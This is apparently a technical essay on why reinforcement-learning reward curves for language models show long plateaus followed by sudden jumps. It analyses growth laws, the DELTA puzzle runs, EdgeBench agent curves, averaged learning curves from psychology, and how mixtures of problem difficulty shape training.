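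The 27 easiest problems reached an average pass rate above 95% within 640 updates under all three algorithms. The study plots the average pass rate for the 410 problems in the middle and, for the 63 unsolved problems, the share with at least one correct answer out of 32.

The second measure increases while a problem's pass rate is still low. A problem with a pass rate of 2% has a 48% chance of at least one success in 32 answers, and one with a pass rate of 10% has a 97% chance. The curve for the hard problems can therefore approach its maximum while the model still answers most of them wrong 90% of the time.

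The size of the three groups limits how much each could add to the overall improvement. Under GRPO, average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33.0% to 68.9%, or 35.9 points. Solving all 63 unsolved problems every time would have added 12.6 points, and perfecting the 27 easiest would have added at most 1.4. At least 21.9 points, about three fifths of the total, must therefore have come from the other problems, which the model could already solve sometimes. First successes on unsolved problems were not the main source of improvement in this run, though the run started at 33.0% accuracy rather than on a plateau near zero.

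These curves are an indirect test for two further reasons. The model never trained on groups of answers to the test problems, so their pass rates rose only through transfer from other problems. The curves are also averages, so they cannot show whether the pass rates of single problems jumped suddenly.

*LIMR*, by Li, Zou and Liu (2025), scores each training problem by how closely its reward curve follows the average curve. These scores also provide little evidence about whether individual curves are S-shaped, because a problem could score poorly if the model always solved it, never solved it, or switched abruptly from failing to solving it while the average was barely changing.

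### What a direct test would take

A direct test would fit several shapes, such as a constant, a single step and a logistic curve, to each problem's success counts and see which best predicts measurements left out of the fit. The counts follow a binomial distribution, so the fit can allow for noise exactly. Li, Chen and Lu's record of school mathematics problems, with 32 rollouts at each of 14 points, comes closest to the data this test needs.

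Measuring the steep middle of the curve would take fairly little compute. Sampling 64 rollouts for each of 100 problems at 14 saved versions of the model takes about 90,000 in total, while Mao and colleagues used 737,000 to train their smallest mathematics model once. Fresh samples would also avoid the bias from selecting problems because of one lucky group.

Measuring pass rates on the plateau takes far more rollouts. For small pass rates, the standard error as a fraction of the pass rate is about $1/\sqrt{Gp}$. Measuring a pass rate of 0.1% to within a third of its value therefore takes 9,000 rollouts, or 12.6 million for the same 100 problems and 14 versions. With far fewer rollouts, a hard problem's record is a row of zeros whether its pass rate is constant or has already grown tenfold.

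## When many individual rises add up to a sudden jump

It is unclear from the records of single problems whether every problem's pass rate rises abruptly. Even if it does, the average reward could rise at almost any speed, because its slope depends mostly on when each problem's pass rate rises.

### Flip times set the slope of the average

Let $N$ problems all rise from 0 to 1 along the same curve $s$, with problem $i$ halfway up at step $\tau_i$. The aggregate curve is

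$$A(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(t-\tau_i)$$

If each flip is quick, $A(t)$ is the share of problems that have flipped by step $t$. Even when the single-problem curves are equally abrupt, the average can rise slowly or quickly depending on how the flips are spread over training. If 1,000 problems flip evenly over 500 steps, two flip per step and the average rises by 0.2 percentage points per step. If they flip evenly over 20 steps, 50 flip per step and the average rises by 5 points per step.

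When flip times vary widely, the speed of each flip has little effect on the width of the average curve. The squared width of that curve is the variance of the flip times plus the squared width of a single rise. If the flip times have a standard deviation of 100 steps and a single rise has a width of 10, the average curve has a width of $\sqrt{100^2+10^2}$, or about 100.5 steps. Making every flip instantaneous would narrow it by only half a step.

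A sudden rise in the average pass rate reveals much more about single problems than a gradual one does. If the average rises from 5% to 95% within 20 steps, the mean increase is 90 points. No problem can rise by more than 100 points, so at least 80% of them must have risen by 50 or more. Most problems therefore rose quickly and at about the same time. A smaller jump, such as from 20% to 40%, is ambiguous because a fifth of the problems may have gone from 0% to 100%, or all of them may have risen by 20 points.

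### Separate luck gives no delayed jump

In the simplest version of the explanation, each problem waits for its own first success and flips soon after. If all problems are equally hard and wait $T$ steps on average, the solved share is

$$x(t) = 1-e^{-t/T}$$

The average curve's slope is $e^{-t/T}/T$, which is largest at the start. With $T=500$, the average rises by 0.2 percentage points per step at first and by 0.07 per step at step 500. The curve has no initial plateau because the model happens to solve some problems right away.

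Mixing easy and hard problems doesn't produce a plateau followed by a jump either, as long as each problem has a separate wait for success and its chance of success stays constant. The aggregate is then a weighted average of such curves with different values of $T$. Each curve slows down from the first step, so their average does too.

A delay does appear if a problem needs several successes before it flips. If it needs $k$ successes, each with the same average wait, the standard deviation of the total wait is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times its mean. Each problem would need about 500 successes before flipping for the flips to come after 450 steps on average with a standard deviation of only 20 steps. On a plateau near zero reward, problems get far fewer successes than that.

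Separate problems could also flip together if they all started at the same pass rate and followed a growth law closely, with chance differences averaging out. But the starting rates might have to be nearly identical. Under the single-logit law for Dr. GRPO, a problem that starts at 0.1% takes 1,013 time units to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.2% takes 511. The flip itself, from 10% to 90%, takes only 27 units, so a twofold difference in starting rate puts the two flips about 500 units apart, many times the length of either one.

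The same difference matters less under the KL-limited law for Dr. GRPO. It delays one problem by only 0.7 units, while the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.4. However, each problem's own curve is gradual under that law.

### Rises that help one another

All problems share the model's parameters, so solving some of them can make others easier. A simple equation illustrates what this does to the average:

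$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (a+bx)(1-x)$$

Here $x$ is the solved share, $a$ is the rate at which an unsolved problem gets solved by its own luck, and $bx$ is the extra rate due to the problems already solved. The equation is an illustration and does not follow from GRPO. Starting from $x=0$, its solution is

$$x(t) = \frac{1-e^{-(a+b)t}}{1+\frac{b}{a}\,e^{-(a+b)t}}$$

The table compares $a=0.001$ and $b=0.1$ with the same luck and no help.

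| Step | Solved without help ($b=0$) | Solved with help ($b=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 46 | 4.5% | 51% |
| 60 | 5.8% | 81% |
| 80 | 7.7% | 97% |

When solving one problem helps the model solve others, the curve is steepest at $t=\ln(b/a)/(a+b)$, or about step 46, when it rises by 2.6 points a step, compared with 0.1 at the start. This delay appears only if $b$ is larger than $a$. Otherwise the model solves the problems by luck before solving some can help it much with others, and the curve is again steepest at the start.

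One possible source of this help is a stock of strategies that work for many problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, model an answer in two stages, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They derive how training on problems $x_1,\dots,x_n$ changes the probability of choosing strategy $z$ on another problem $x'$:

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x')\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

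The exponent $c_i$ measures how much the features of $x'$ overlap with those of $x_i$. If there are only two strategies, the change in log-odds on $x'$ is the sum of the changes on the training problems, weighted by $c_i$. Many small overlaps can therefore add up to a large effect. Suppose 100 training problems each overlap with $x'$ by 0.05, and the log-odds of the right strategy rise by 0.4 on each. The log-odds on $x'$ then rise by 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2, which raises the chance of picking the right strategy from 1% to about 7%.

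The theorem assumes that the training problems do not overlap with each other, so it describes how learning spreads to new problems. Overlap among the training problems should link their rises in the same way, but changes on one problem would then feed back into the others, and the formula would no longer give the whole result.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in a model's answers before and after training, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the untrained model used three strategies and the trained model used binary search every time. On another, the untrained model always compared pairs directly, and the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16 answers. These two examples are consistent with a shared strategy, but they are too few to show how common it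 is.

### A jump on one family of puzzles

The clearest jump on record occurred in a run by Sun and colleagues, who built the DELTA benchmark to study such jumps. DELTA generates families of programming problems from templates, so problems in the same family need similar solutions.

Their main experiment uses puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small text language for describing the factories, which no model could have seen in its training data. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly the robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. The family has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles.

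The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, never solved a puzzle in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a program that passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the *fraction* of tests that its program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Finally, they switched the warmed-up model back to the all-or-nothing reward, which led to the 450 or so steps below 1% and the sudden climb to nearly 100%.

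They saw the same pattern in three other runs:

- The same model jumped on REGEX, a *Manufactoria* family with more complicated patterns. When training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles, its performance collapsed.
- Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, jumped on HAS.
- Qwen3-4B-Instruct also jumped on BouncingSim, where it has to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The training set had 6,000 problems in six families. Around step 200, the share of fully correct programs rose from near zero to about 70%. This run needed no warm-up, because the model could already solve a few of the problems.

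The jump therefore occurs in more than one model and puzzle family. But all four runs used template-generated problems, which are much more alike than those in an ordinary mathematics dataset. If similarity makes problems switch from unsolved to solved together, a jump is most likely in datasets like these.

Not every run jumped. On PREPEND, a harder *Manufactoria* family, the partial reward rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program. On REGEX without a warm-up, the model improved slowly, with occasional setbacks. The same puzzles can thus give a sudden or a gradual curve, depending on how training begins.

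### Successes during the plateau

A success rate just under 1% can still produce several successes per step, because each step of these runs included 768 rollouts (16 on each of 48 puzzles). On average, between seven and eight of those rollouts would be correct. If all puzzles were equally hard, about seven of the 48 groups would be mixed and give a gradient.

Successes were probably much rarer early on the plateau. Sun and colleagues put the success rate at the end of the warm-up at no more than 0.01%. At 0.01%, the model would produce one correct program every 13 steps, and about 35 in 450 steps even if the rate never rose.

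So the model very likely had dozens of successes, and perhaps a few thousand, in the 450 steps before the average moved visibly. The plateau ended when successes began to raise the pass rate quickly, not when the first one occurred.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* suggests why a model might learn so little from its early successes. In the paper's simplified task, most early successes are lucky guesses, in which the model reaches the right answer despite mistakes in its reasoning. The updates from these guesses point in random directions and largely cancel out. The model improves quickly only once it can produce correct reasoning often enough. It is unknown whether the early correct programs in DELTA were lucky in this sense.

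Having too few successes was probably also part of the problem. In one variant, Sun and colleagues saved correct programs and added up to three of them to the group whenever the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, though the climb after it was slower than in the ordinary run. When they also showed the model the tests it had failed and let it continue its answer, the jump came earlier too, but training became less stable.

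There is strong evidence that a run does not learn each puzzle separately. In 450 steps, it visits each of the 742 puzzles about 29 times and samples 466 programs for it. At a success rate below 1%, fewer than five of those programs are correct on average. If each puzzle flipped after its own fifth success, the flip times would have a standard deviation of about 45% of their mean, or some 200 steps, so the average would rise over several hundred steps.

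Tests on new problems support this. After the BouncingSim run, Sun and colleagues found that the model solved 70–85% of new problems of the same kinds and difficulty. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features that had appeared only separately in training, such as a moving box and gravity. Before the run, it had solved almost none of these. Since the model had never trained on any of the test problems, it must have learned a general way of writing such simulations rather than learning each problem separately.

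### One shared skill as a single S-curve

If the model learns one skill that solves a whole family of problems, the family behaves roughly like a single problem. The growth laws for single problems then apply directly to the family's average, and the length of the plateau gives a rough test of those laws.

The next table shows how long the rest of the climb would take if the pass rate $p$ stayed below 1% for exactly 450 steps after the switch to the all-or-nothing reward. Both laws are the ones for Dr. GRPO. Near zero, the pass rate grows in proportion to $p$ under the logistic (KL-limited) law and to $p^2$ under the single-logit law.

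| Growth law | Pass rate at the switch | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.01% | 234 steps | 428 steps |
| Logistic | 0.2% | 667 steps | 1,223 steps |
| Single logit | 0.01% | 4 steps | 1 step |
| Single logit | 0.2% | 106 steps | 30 steps |

Under the logistic law, the climb takes longer than the plateau, so it would not look sudden. Under the single-logit law, the climb takes at most 30 steps once the pass rate reaches 10%. A jump like the one in DELTA therefore suggests that the pass rate grew more slowly on the plateau than it would have under exponential growth at the later rate. GRPO with small groups and a single logit behaves much like the single-logit law, because its early growth is also proportional to $p^2$.

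The equation for problems that help one another has the same difficulty as the logistic law, because its early growth is proportional to the solved share. Rising from 1% to 99% in 100 steps requires a $b$ of about 0.09. At that rate, the solved share 450 steps before it reaches 1% would be around $10^{-20}$, which is far too low for a model that already produces an occasional correct program. Mutual help at a constant rate can explain why problems flip together, but not why such a long plateau ends so suddenly.

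This test is crude because it ignores noise and differences between puzzles, and its result depends heavily on the exact pass rate at the switch. The strength of the help may also change during training, for instance if a half-learned skill is useless until the model learns the last part.

### A smooth average of tasks with sudden breakthroughs

Averages can look very different when progress on one task cannot help with another. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gave AI agents 134 long tasks in fields such as software engineering, science and formal mathematics, with at least 12 hours for each. The agents improved within a run by trying things and reading the feedback. The models' weights stayed fixed, so this was not reinforcement learning. Because each task had its own runs, a breakthrough on one could not spread to the others.

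Some single-task curves rose smoothly, and others had long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the first detected gravitational-wave signal from the raw data. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points, and the best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps.

The average over all 134 tasks was smooth. The team fitted it with

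$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time spent on a task, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and $\beta$ sets the steepness. Over the five models tested, the mean $R^2$ was 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit also improved steadily as the average took in more tasks, which is what happens when breakthroughs come at different times.

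Such a high $R^2$ is weak evidence for this particular formula. The curves plot the best score so far, which can only rise, and averages of many rising curves are easy to fit. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.390 for this one. A straight line against the logarithm of time had an error of 0.717.

The averages also show no delayed jump. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, so it earned three quarters of its final score in the first sixth of the time. We would expect the curve to slow like this if the waits are separate, although some of the early points reflect what the model could do on its first attempt.

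The team explains the curve differently. In their theory, a task consists of many small units of score, and each unit that an agent has earned helps it earn others. With $x$ for the share earned and $u$ for the logarithm of time, this gives

$$\frac{dx}{du} = \beta x(1-x)$$

This curve describes one task. The average over tasks follows it only if the tasks reach their midpoints at similar times and progress at similar speeds. The team notes that the law can fail when the midpoints are far apart or when a task has a bottleneck.

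However, the smooth average can't show whether units help one another, because the timing of separate sudden improvements could produce the same curve. The fitted formula is also the cumulative distribution function of the log-logistic distribution. If every task improved in one sudden step, and the times of those steps followed that distribution, the average would match the formula exactly.

A separate experiment does show that earlier progress helps within a task. On 17 tasks, *EdgeBench* compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best fresh attempts averaged 36.1. Fresh attempts can improve only through luck, so the difference comes from the progress the agent had built up earlier in the run.

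### What psychologists learned about averaged curves

Psychologists met this problem decades earlier, when they averaged the learning curves of many animals or people. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn to sort things into categories, recounts William Estes's 1956 warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. If each participant discovers the rule suddenly but at a different time, the average at any point mixes those who know it with those who don't, so the group appears to learn gradually.

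Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that this practice helped make reward learning in animals look slow. They cite later work that examined the problem directly, including a 2004 analysis by Gallistel and colleagues. Averaging within a training session can similarly smooth over a rapid improvement midway through it.

They suggest aligning the animals' learning curves at the moment each animal first reaches a set level of performance, rather than at the start of training, and then averaging them. If the animals learn suddenly, the aligned average shows a steep rise that the ordinary average blurs.

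The same method would work for the pass rates of single problems, but chance results in small groups can mislead. If problems are aligned at the first visit on which at least four of eight rollouts are correct, even a problem with a constant pass rate of 20% will eventually qualify, because about 6% of its groups meet that threshold by chance. Aligning many such problems creates an artificial spike. After a real flip, the pass rate would stay high on later visits, and checking for this with fresh rollouts would avoid the bias.

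Individual learning isn't always sudden either. The psychologist Harris fitted curves to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats learning when to expect food. Many rats started to respond only after a delay, but their response rates then rose fairly gradually. Harris could fit the data with a model in which learning grows smoothly from the first trial but affects behaviour only above a threshold. This model fitted as well as the more flexible curve that Gallistel and colleagues had proposed. Steady learning that doesn't show in behaviour at first can therefore produce a plateau followed by a rise.

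Animals in separate cages do not learn from one another, so the times when their performance jumps are independent, and their average tends to rise gradually. In reinforcement learning, the training problems share a model, so their jumps can coincide and the average can rise suddenly, which would be a strange coincidence among rats.

### S-shaped fits of large training runs

Large runs on mixed mathematics problems tend to give smooth curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models for up to 100,000 GPU-hours and measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of training. They describe the gain with an S-shaped formula:

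$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. The run has made half of the possible gain when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the remaining 50,000.

The formula has the same shape as the *EdgeBench* curve, and it is a symmetrical S only against the *logarithm* of compute. On an ordinary axis, for $B$ above 1, it is steepest at

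$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{B-1}{B+1}\right)^{1/B}$$

which always comes before half of the gain. The table applies this to four of the fitted curves.

| Fitted curve | $B$ | Steepest point | 10% of the gain | 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run, 8-billion-parameter model | 1.92 | 1,390 | 810 | 8,000 |
| Same model, larger batches | 1.70 | 4,900 | 3,000 | 39,700 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 1.65 | 1,810 | 1,120 | 16,100 |
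| Programming problems in a mixed run | 1.09 | 94 | 220 | 12,600 |

*Compute in GPU-hours, calculated from the fitted values.*

None of these is a sudden jump. The 100,000 GPU-hour run, which used larger batches, took 7,400 steps. If each step took equally long, the climb from 10% to 90% of the gain lasted about 2,700 steps.

The slow start in the formula may also be partly an artefact. Khatri and colleagues usually fitted their curves only to data after the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and in the standard run the steepest point comes before that. In the part they left out, which covers roughly the first pass through the data, they report that the reward rose rapidly and almost in a straight line. Much of the S in that run thus lies outside the data behind the fit. (For the largest run, including the early data made little difference to the fitted values.)

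These models had also learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning, so they probably solved many of the problems from the start. Their smooth curves are consistent with the jumps in DELTA, where the model started near zero on a single family of very similar puzzles.

Cheng and colleagues give another reason for caution about the S-shape. In their theory, both the S-shaped formula and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can approximate the gains from training over a limited range. They fitted such curves to their own runs, and the curves predicted later performance better or worse depending on the mix of training problems and the kind of problem tested.

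For a run that is still on its plateau, a fit of this kind would be of little use. When $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula reduces to

$$R_C - R_0 \approx \frac{A-R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{\,B}}\;C^B$$

The ceiling and the midpoint then appear only in one combined factor, so even perfect early measurements may be unable to distinguish a run that will level off at 20% from one that will reach 90% much later. The successful forecast for the largest run used data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, well past its midpoint of about 10,900, whereas a developer looking at a flat curve at step 300 has no data from beyond the midpoint.

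## How the mix of easy and hard problems shapes the curve

DELTA's clearest jump in reward occurred on a set of very similar puzzles, while reward tends to climb smoothly in large runs on mixed mathematics problems. The mix of difficulties can explain part of this difference, even if training affects every problem in the same way.

### The same shift for every problem

Suppose that training raises the log-odds of success by the same amount, $s$, on every problem. If problem $i$ starts at log-odds $z_i$, the average accuracy over $N$ problems is

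$$A(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_i+s)}}$$

Each term has the form of the Rasch model, a standard model of exam results in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits the Rasch model to the answers of many language models. Here, the ability of a single language model grows by $s$ while the difficulties stay fixed.

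The table compares three mixtures. In the first, every problem starts at a pass rate of 1%. In the second, the starting log-odds are spread evenly from −9.2 to 0, which corresponds to pass rates from 0.01% to 50%. In the third, half the problems start at 10% and half at 0.001%.

| Starting pass rates | $s=0$ | $s=3.6$ | $s=5.6$ | $s=9.2$ | $s=13$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1% | 1% | 27% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
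| Even spread | 8% | 39% | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| Two clusters | 5% | 40% | 49% | 54% | 91% |

Increasing $s$ from 3.6 to 5.6 raises the first average from 27% to 73%, but the second only from 39% to 61%. With two clusters, the curve rises in two steps, because the easy half is nearly learned before the hard half visibly starts to improve.

The mixture alone does not produce a sudden jump, however. The slope of the average is

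$$\frac{dA}{ds} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

which is never more than 0.25. If $s$ grew at a constant speed, problems that all started at 1% would follow the same gentle logistic curve as under the KL-limited law for Dr. GRPO. For a long plateau and a short climb, $s$ itself has to speed up.

### How the mixture sets the pace

Under gradient ascent, the growth of $s$ speeds up. If $s$ is the only parameter and training follows the gradient of the average pass rate $A$, $s$ grows at the rate $dA/ds$. Problems with pass rates near one half raise $s$ quickly, while those near 0 or 1 contribute almost nothing.

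| Starting pass rates | Time until the average reaches 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1% | 95 | 27 |
| Even spread | 7 | 89 |

The two runs take a similar time, but reward plateaus and then jumps in the first, while it climbs steadily in the second. When all the problems are identical, the model reduces to the single-logit law for one problem. With an even spread, some problems are always partway through their rise, so the gradient never vanishes.

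With the two clusters, each half takes about 53 units to rise from 10% to 90%. Between the two rises, the average stays between 45% and 55% for about 310 units. During that wait, the gradient comes from the last few failures on easy problems and the first few successes on hard ones. For widely separated clusters of equal size, the wait is roughly

$$T \approx \pi\sqrt{\frac{\text{odds of success on an easy problem}}{\text{odds of success on a hard problem}}}$$

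with both odds taken at the start of training. Making the hard cluster 100 times harder therefore makes the wait about ten times longer.

The easy problems still help a great deal. Without them, the hard cluster would need about 100,000 units to reach a 50% pass rate, compared with about 390 in the mixture. Dividing the problems equally among three clusters, with the third halfway between the other two in log-odds, would reduce the 390 units to about 175.

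All of this rests on the strong assumption that every problem moves by the same amount. A common extension of the Rasch model gives each problem its own slope, so the same gain in ability moves some problems more than others. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) fitted both versions to language models' results and found that they ranked problems by difficulty almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 for programming, 0.97 for mathematics and 0.94 for a third set labelled SAT. However, problems can have the same difficulty ranking in both versions and still have very different slopes. The results also came from different models, and the differences between models may not resemble the changes within one training run.

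### A theory of chained steps

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, derives a similar pattern for a small transformer. The transformer receives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations. It has to apply them in order, writing down each new state, and it gets a reward of 1 if the last state is right. One part of the network can already apply any single operation and stays fixed. Training changes only the attention, which has to find the right operation in the list at each step.

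Let $\Delta$ be the margin at one step, meaning the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated state. If there are $d$ possible states, the expected reward and its gradient are approximately

$$J_L \approx \frac{1}{d} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{d}\Big)\Delta^L, \qquad \text{gradient} \;\propto\; \Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The term $1/d$ is the reward for blind guessing. The factor $\Delta^L$ is tiny for long chains unless almost every step is right, and $1-\Delta$ goes to zero when little is left to learn. The next table gives the product of these two factors for three chain lengths.

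| Margin per step ($\Delta$) | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.0000087 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

A 5-step problem gives about 7,500 times as much gradient as a 45-step problem at a margin of 0.8, but only 1.5 times as much at 0.99. Problems of all lengths use the same attention, so training on short chains also raises the margin on long ones until they begin to contribute gradient too. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the model learns the problems from easy to hard without anyone putting them in that order.

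The margin shrinks with length, though, because a longer list contains more wrong operations, and each takes some of the attention. If the attention puts 90% of its weight on the right operation in a list of 5, the same parameters would put 72% on the right one in a list of 15 and 51% in a list of 35. Long chains therefore have more steps to get right and a smaller margin at each step.

### Large gaps and small gaps

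Huang and colleagues study mixtures in which each length is $R$ times the one before. The longer length takes over as the main source of gradient roughly when

$$\big(\Delta_{\text{long}}\big)^{L_{\text{long}}} \approx 1-\Delta_{\text{short}}$$

The left side is the chance of solving a problem of the longer length by correct reasoning, and the right side is how much remains to be learned at the shorter length. If $R$ is moderate, the two sides become equal while much remains to be learned at the shorter length. The gradient then stays sizeable throughout, and learning moves from one length to the next.

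If $R$ is large, the model needs much sharper attention before the longer length provides a useful gradient. By then the model almost never fails on the shorter length, so the gradient from the shorter length is tiny too. Attention keeps improving, but so slowly that neither length's reward visibly changes. Once the longer length becomes learnable, its reward rises quickly.

The theorems measure the plateau from the moment the shorter length reaches a reward of 0.99 until the longer one reaches 0.01. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its length is

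$$T_{\text{large }R} \approx \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,C-1}, \qquad T_{\text{moderate }R} \lesssim \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,C-1-\frac{C^2}{C+R}}$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the longest length, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $C$ is a constant that reflects how strongly the fixed part of the network responds to well-aimed attention. In both cases, the climb from 0.01 to 0.99 takes at most about $L_{\max}/\eta$ times the new length. When $R$ is large and there are many states, the climb is far shorter than the plateau.

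These results hold in the limit of infinitely many states, and "large" means that $R$ grows with the number of states. They do not give a particular ratio at which steady progress turns into plateaus and jumps, and the second formula suggests that the change is gradual. With 100 states and $C=5$, increasing $R$ from 3 to 7 raises the upper limit on the plateau about 120-fold.

### Tests on synthetic chains and multiplication

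The first test used a similar small network with 96 states. When trained only on 5-step problems, it learned them almost perfectly, but in separate runs on 15-step and 45-step problems the reward stayed nearly flat. When trained on a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps ($R=3$), it learned the shorter problems first and then the longer ones, with only short plateaus. In a mixture of 5 and 35 steps ($R=7$), the reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

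The comparison supports the claim about gaps, especially since the first mixture contained longer problems than the second. It does not confirm the claim about jumps, because reward never jumped in the run with the large gap.

The second test used real language models and ordinary GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Each problem asked for the product of two $N$-digit numbers, and the reward was 1 only for the exact answer. Huang and colleagues trained the models for 1,000 steps and tested them on 200 new problems for each $N$.

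Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained on three or four digits alone. When it trained on five digits alone, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned four, five and six digits in separate runs, and each time it also improved on some lengths it had not trained on.

For the mixtures, the number of digits understates the gaps in difficulty. Multiplying two $N$-digit numbers by hand takes $N^2$ single-digit products, so going from three digits to six quadruples the work. The last two columns of the table use $N^2$ as a rough measure of difficulty.

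| Model | Digits in the mixture | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, small gaps | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| 1.5B, large gaps | 3, 6, 9 | 4× | 2.3× |
| 4B, small gaps | 4, 6, 10 | 2.3× | 2.8× |
| 4B, large gaps | 4, 10, 18 | 6.3× | 3.2× |

With small gaps, accuracy on each length began rising quickly soon after accuracy on the previous length had clearly improved, and even the longest problems reached non-trivial accuracy. With large gaps, accuracy on the second length went through a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero to the end.

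The comparison for the smaller model is more convincing because nine digits is the longest length in both of its mixtures. Nine-digit problems made up only a seventh of the mixture with small gaps and a third of the other, yet the model made progress on them only in the mixture with small gaps. For the larger model, the longest length differs between mixtures, and the model could have failed at 18-digit multiplication in any mixture. Its results on ten digits are easier to compare, since ten-digit problems made up a third of both mixtures.

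The flat stretches in such a staircase are at different heights from the near-zero plateau in DELTA. In the mixture of 3-, 6- and 9-digit problems, a model that has mastered only the 3-digit ones has an average reward of about one third. The average stays near zero only if the model almost never solves even the easiest problems in the mixture.

### Plateaus without unanimous groups

The theory of chained steps also undermines part of the simple explanation, in which a plateau is a wait for a first success. Huang and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without groups, using the exact expected gradient. This gradient averages over every possible rollout, weighted by its probability, so even the rarest success contributes from the first training step. Plateaus still occur because the expected gradient is tiny.

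Successes on the long problems are not especially rare in this experiment. With 96 states, a random guess is right about once in 96 attempts, so a batch of 512 problems, half of them with 35 steps, would contain two or three lucky successes on the long ones. The model still made no visible progress on them, because a lucky guess gives almost no information about which steps were right.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation would do little to offset the small gradients for long chains at the start of training. These gradients shrink exponentially with chain length, while the division enlarges them by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ at most, or ten for 100 states, because the pass rate in this task never falls much below $1/d$.

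*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) gives an even clearer example. The model is given two separate chains of $n$ points each and a starting point on one of them. It has to find the end of that chain. At each step it can move forwards, move backwards or switch chains, and the attempt ends when it reaches the end of either chain. If the starting point is far from the end, an untrained model will almost certainly lose track of which chain it started on, so it reaches the correct end only about half the time.

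At a pass rate of one half, more than 99% of groups of eight would be mixed. Even so, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. If a share $c$ of the problems starts within a fixed number of steps of the end, the model learns to move forwards in a time proportional to at most $n^2/c$, and it can then solve problems from any starting point. (The second proof also restricts the other problems to distant starting points, which the researchers think is unnecessary.)

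They tested this on language models with problems made of linked equations, where complexity measures how much reasoning the answer requires. A "hard" training set contained only problems of the highest complexity, and a "mixed" set contained equal shares of problems at every complexity up to a limit.

| Training problems | Accuracy on problems of complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
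| Complexities 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Complexities 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

*Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.*

The model did far better on the hardest problems after training on a mixture, even one that left those problems out. Greater variety could have explained this gain, so Ran-Milo and colleagues also compared training sets with equal numbers of complexity levels and equal shares of the hardest problems. Including simple problems still helped substantially, but training on very simple problems alone did not work.

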